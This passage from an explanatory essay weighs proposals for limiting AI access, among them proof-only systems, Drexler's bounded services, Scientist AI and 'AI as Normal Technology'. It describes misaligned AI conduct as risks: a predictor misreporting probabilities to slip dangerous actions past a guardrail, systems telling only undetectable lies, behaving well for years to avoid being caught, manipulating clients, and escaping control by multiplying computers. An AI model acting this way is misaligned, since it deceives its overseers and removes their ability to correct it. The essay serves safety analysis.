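The value minus the expected harm is 58 for suggesting molecules and 50 for running the laboratory. But if the company had to pay for only a quarter of any harm, it would expect to gain 59.5 from the suggestions and 87.5 from letting the system run the laboratory. If the law made the company pay for all the harm, it would do best to let the system only suggest molecules.

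Yudkowsky and Soares say that companies are already giving AI systems wide access. An assistant that can read a customer's email and browse the web can earn its company more money, and a cautious company may lose business to a less cautious one. They point out that developers train their models on computers connected to the internet, and that the software around the models has flaws. They cite a study that found 20 vulnerabilities in 11 frameworks built around language models. Of those vulnerabilities, 19 let an attacker run code remotely.

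### The challenge to name a theorem

The proof-only system seems to escape the dilemma because a program can check its proofs without people having to read them. Yudkowsky and Soares respond in *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?* by asking which theorem would let people stop the next AI system from acquiring a biology laboratory and ruining the future.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe two common answers. Some people propose a worldwide ban on AI systems that do anything except output proofs to a checker. The ban might work, but the proofs would add nothing to its protection. Others are confident that somebody will think of a statement important enough to prove. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that finding the statement is the hard part. Nobody can ask for a proof of "I am safe to use", because that is not a mathematical statement. Anyone who could define safety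 precisely enough for a proof would probably understand intelligence well enough to design a safe system without one.

They suspect that people who defend narrow systems imagine a tightly restricted system when discussing its dangers and an almost unrestricted one when discussing its benefits. They give the example of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in the 1990s but did not lead people to expect an economic transformation. They say ChatGPT did because it is more general.

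This is a good reply to anyone who claims that a proof-writing system could protect the world from other AI systems. It is much weaker against the claim that such a system could be useful, since a technology can be useful without protecting the world. A mathematician may want a proof for its own sake. An engineer may want a proof that the software in a medical pump can never exceed a certain dose, which is possible if the engineer states the requirement correctly.

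Narrow uses could also help limit other systems' access. If a prover showed that security software lacked a certain kind of flaw, no hacker, however skilled, could exploit that kind of flaw. But a proof about software would not stop an employee from giving a persuasive system the password.

### Drexler's bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposes that instead of a single general agent, people use many AI services that each perform a bounded task, including some that develop new services. Together, these services could eventually do anything a general agent could. He gives language translation as an example of a safe service that could reach superhuman ability.

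Drexler argues that a system can have broad knowledge and still keep to a narrow task. A translator may need to know a lot about medicine to translate a medical article, and about people to translate a joke. He argues that developers can constrain a service by restricting the information and resources that go into and out of it, whereas Hubinger's STEM AI would rely on the system's ignorance.

Drexler makes a related point about advice. Suppose developers train a financial adviser by rewarding it when its clients end up rich. It may learn to pressure clients into the investments it recommends, because that raises its reward. Developers could instead reward it for accurately predicting how each investment would turn out if the client chose it. It would then have no incentive to influence the client's choice. Drexler concedes that competition may still favour systems whose messages are appealing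 in harmful ways.

Carlsmith also sees advantages in specialization. A system that is excellent at one kind of science but bad at hacking, persuasion and investing seems much less dangerous than a general one, and about as useful for curing cancer. But he notes that people may prefer general systems. A factory owner would rather not buy new robots every time the product changes, and most people would rather have one assistant than separate ones for email, scheduling and travel. Developers may also find it easiest to train a general model first and specialize it later, in which case the narrow product may still have broad skills.

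Bounded services can also combine into an unbounded system. If an assistant can call one service that reads files, another that writes messages and a third that makes payments, it has the access of all three. Carlsmith notes that well-coordinated specialized systems may act as a general agent. Drexler says that his model brings "ample risks" and that services could help someone build a dangerous agent. He also says that his measures mitigate the problems of controlling general agents but do not solve them.

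### Scientist AI

The *Scientist AI* proposal tries to make wide access safer by removing the system's goals. Bengio and colleagues argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness (preferring some outcomes to others). They think removing any one of the three would prevent most ways of losing control. Their system would be intelligent, but its only actions would be to estimate probabilities.

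One part of the system proposes theories that would explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to estimate the probability of a given answer to a question. The system averages over the theories instead of picking one, and gives more weight to those that are simple and fit the data. Suppose two theories about a new chemical are equally plausible. One implies that a planned experiment is safe, and the other implies a 10% chance of an explosion. The system would report a 5% chance of an explosion, whereas a system that had settled on the first theory would report no danger.

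Each question has one correct probability, given the data and the rules for weighing theories, so a perfectly trained system cannot choose an answer for the effect it would have. Real training only approximates this. Bengio and colleagues say that the methods they would build on have so far worked only with short theories about particular subjects, and that nobody has yet shown how to scale them up.

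They propose using the system to help scientists, research safer AI, and act as a guardrail for other AI systems. *AI Safety* (2026) describes how the guardrail would work when another program plans the actions. If that program proposes installing a software update, the predictor forecasts the consequences, and a further layer compares the forecast with safety limits before allowing the installation.

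Even a system that only makes predictions can affect what it predicts. For example, a share-price forecast moves the price when enough people trade on it. If developers rewarded the system for accurate forecasts, it could learn to make forecasts that come true because people act on them.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes to prevent this with consequence-invariant training, in which the real-world effects of predictions never influence the training. Developers could not even choose between two versions of the predictor by comparing their errors after release, because that might favour the version whose forecasts had changed events. The paper also considers whether a harmful goal could appear by accident, and whether training could produce a dangerous predictor before it produces an honest one.

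Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could also turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal, carrying out the answer, and reporting the result back. The goal and the feedback would come from outside the predictor. They suggest having another copy of the predictor screen questions and answers for danger, but say laws and other social measures are also necessary.

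*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes Scientist AI as a bet that growing ability can go into theories and predictions instead of open-ended agency. If the bet fails, the system's access could be a serious problem, because its answers might guide laboratories and determine which actions other AI systems may take. For example, if a guardrail blocked every action that the system rated as having more than a 1% chance of harm, a system with a hidden goal could let a dangerous action through by reporting 0.9%. Scientist AI therefore removes the need for tight limits on access only if its developers have succeeded in building it without goals.

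### Capability and power

Some writers think the danger of wider access is exaggerated because AI systems do not easily turn ability into power. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming a rival species. They propose replacing the vague idea of intelligence with two separate ones, capability and power (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). They expect people and organizations to keep most of the control, and more and more jobs to consist of working with and controlling AI.

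A summary of *AI as Normal Technology* says Narayanan and Kapoor attribute human power to the use of tools rather than to raw intelligence. It also lists ways of controlling AI that do not depend on the AI's aims, including least privilege, audits, formal verification and circuit breakers, which halt a system automatically when something goes wrong.

Carlsmith, who is more worried about AI, gives examples that support the distinction. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but they never controlled what happened to mice. A single human without tools or education would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Humans became powerful by accumulating tools and knowledge over many generations. But an AI system would not have to repeat this history, because the tools already exist and many work over the internet. Bengio and colleagues point out that the leader of an organization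 could now do the whole job remotely.

In an episode published by the Carnegie Endowment, Kapoor argues that even capable AI systems need human and institutional choices before they can wield power in the world. This describes well how a system gets its first access, but it is less reliable after that, because a person may make only the first choice in a chain without foreseeing the rest. For example, OpenAI chose to connect its agents to a package server, but nobody there chose to let them into Hugging Face.

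Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, divide power more finely. They write a system's effective power as a function of several things:

effective power = F(ability, autonomy, resources, authority, coordination; surroundings)

The function F is unspecified, so the formula can't produce a number. The formula also doesn't require every input to be high, or imply that raising one always increases the danger. More money, for example, could pay for better monitoring. The formula mainly shows how little a test score reveals about the danger, since the test measures only ability.

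The other inputs can differ from what people intended. A system may have more technical access than it is authorized to have, as when an assistant that is only permitted to read a database has a password that also lets it delete records. Human approval protects little if the reviewer lacks the time or knowledge to judge a request, or has no real power to refuse it. Coordination can increase the effect of many weak systems, but they can also cause a large failure without coordinating, as when many trading agents make the same errors.

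These distinctions support the claim that ability does no harm without access, but they do not show that access will stay limited. Sienicki and Sienicki say that operators may expand a system's role and that some systems may obtain more resources themselves. The initial limits are therefore incomplete evidence about later ones, and somebody has to keep enforcing the limits.

### Slow and visible widening

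If access widens slowly and visibly, people have a chance to correct their mistakes. Carlsmith gives the example of a laboratory that sees an AI system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. He calls such early failures warning shots. They could lead companies to recall products and governments to pass laws, and a frightening enough failure could even lead to an international ban. There are some precedents. Nuclear accidents helped reduce the use of nuclear power in the United States, and people have refrained from cloning humans mainly for ethical reasons.

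He nevertheless thinks relying on warnings would be too optimistic. If developers penalize a lie in training, the system may learn to tell only lies they can't detect. More capable systems are also better at predicting what people will notice, so a fall in incidents could mean that systems have become safer or better at hiding. Some developers may go ahead even when the danger is clear. Climate change is still getting worse, although scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus on climate change in the 1980s.

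Gradual increases in access can also be hard to notice because each addition looks harmless. A tool that reads private files and a tool that sends email may each be acceptable alone, but a system with both can leak the files. Five tools form 10 possible pairs, and 20 tools form 190. A reviewer who approves tools one at a time will miss these combinations unless someone also reviews the system's total access.

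People may become dependent on the system in the meantime. Sienicki and Sienicki note that an organization can keep the legal right and the physical means to switch a system off, yet have no workable way to do without it. If a hospital uses an AI system to schedule operations and no longer has staff who can do it, switching the system off could harm patients. The hospital can avoid this by retaining some staff who know how to schedule operations and having them practise without the system.

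### Fast or hidden widening

People need time to notice a problem, agree on what to do and act. If this takes three months, and a system that has escaped control doubles its number of computers every month, it will have 8 times as many by the time they act. If the number doubles every week, it will have more than 8,000 times as many. Growth could not continue at that rate for long, but switching off the original computer would no longer stop the system.

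Human review is too slow for such a case, so people need automatic limits set in advance. For example, a computing company could cap how many machines any new customer can rent. Carlsmith adds that when AI progresses rapidly, being a few months ahead gives anyone, including a misaligned system, a larger advantage.

Even when access widens slowly, the danger can also be hidden. Carlsmith describes misaligned systems with long-term aims that keep behaving well long after release, because seeking power openly would get them caught. Their operators would see years of good work and might reasonably grant them more access, as they would for a trusted employee. A person would approve each increase, with no earlier incident to warn them.

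A system's good behaviour is weak evidence that a limit on its access works, because the system may never have tried to get past it. Operators can learn more by having skilled people and other AI systems attack the limit, and by repeating the test whenever the system improves or gets a new tool. They still would not know how well the limit would hold against a system more capable than any of the attackers.
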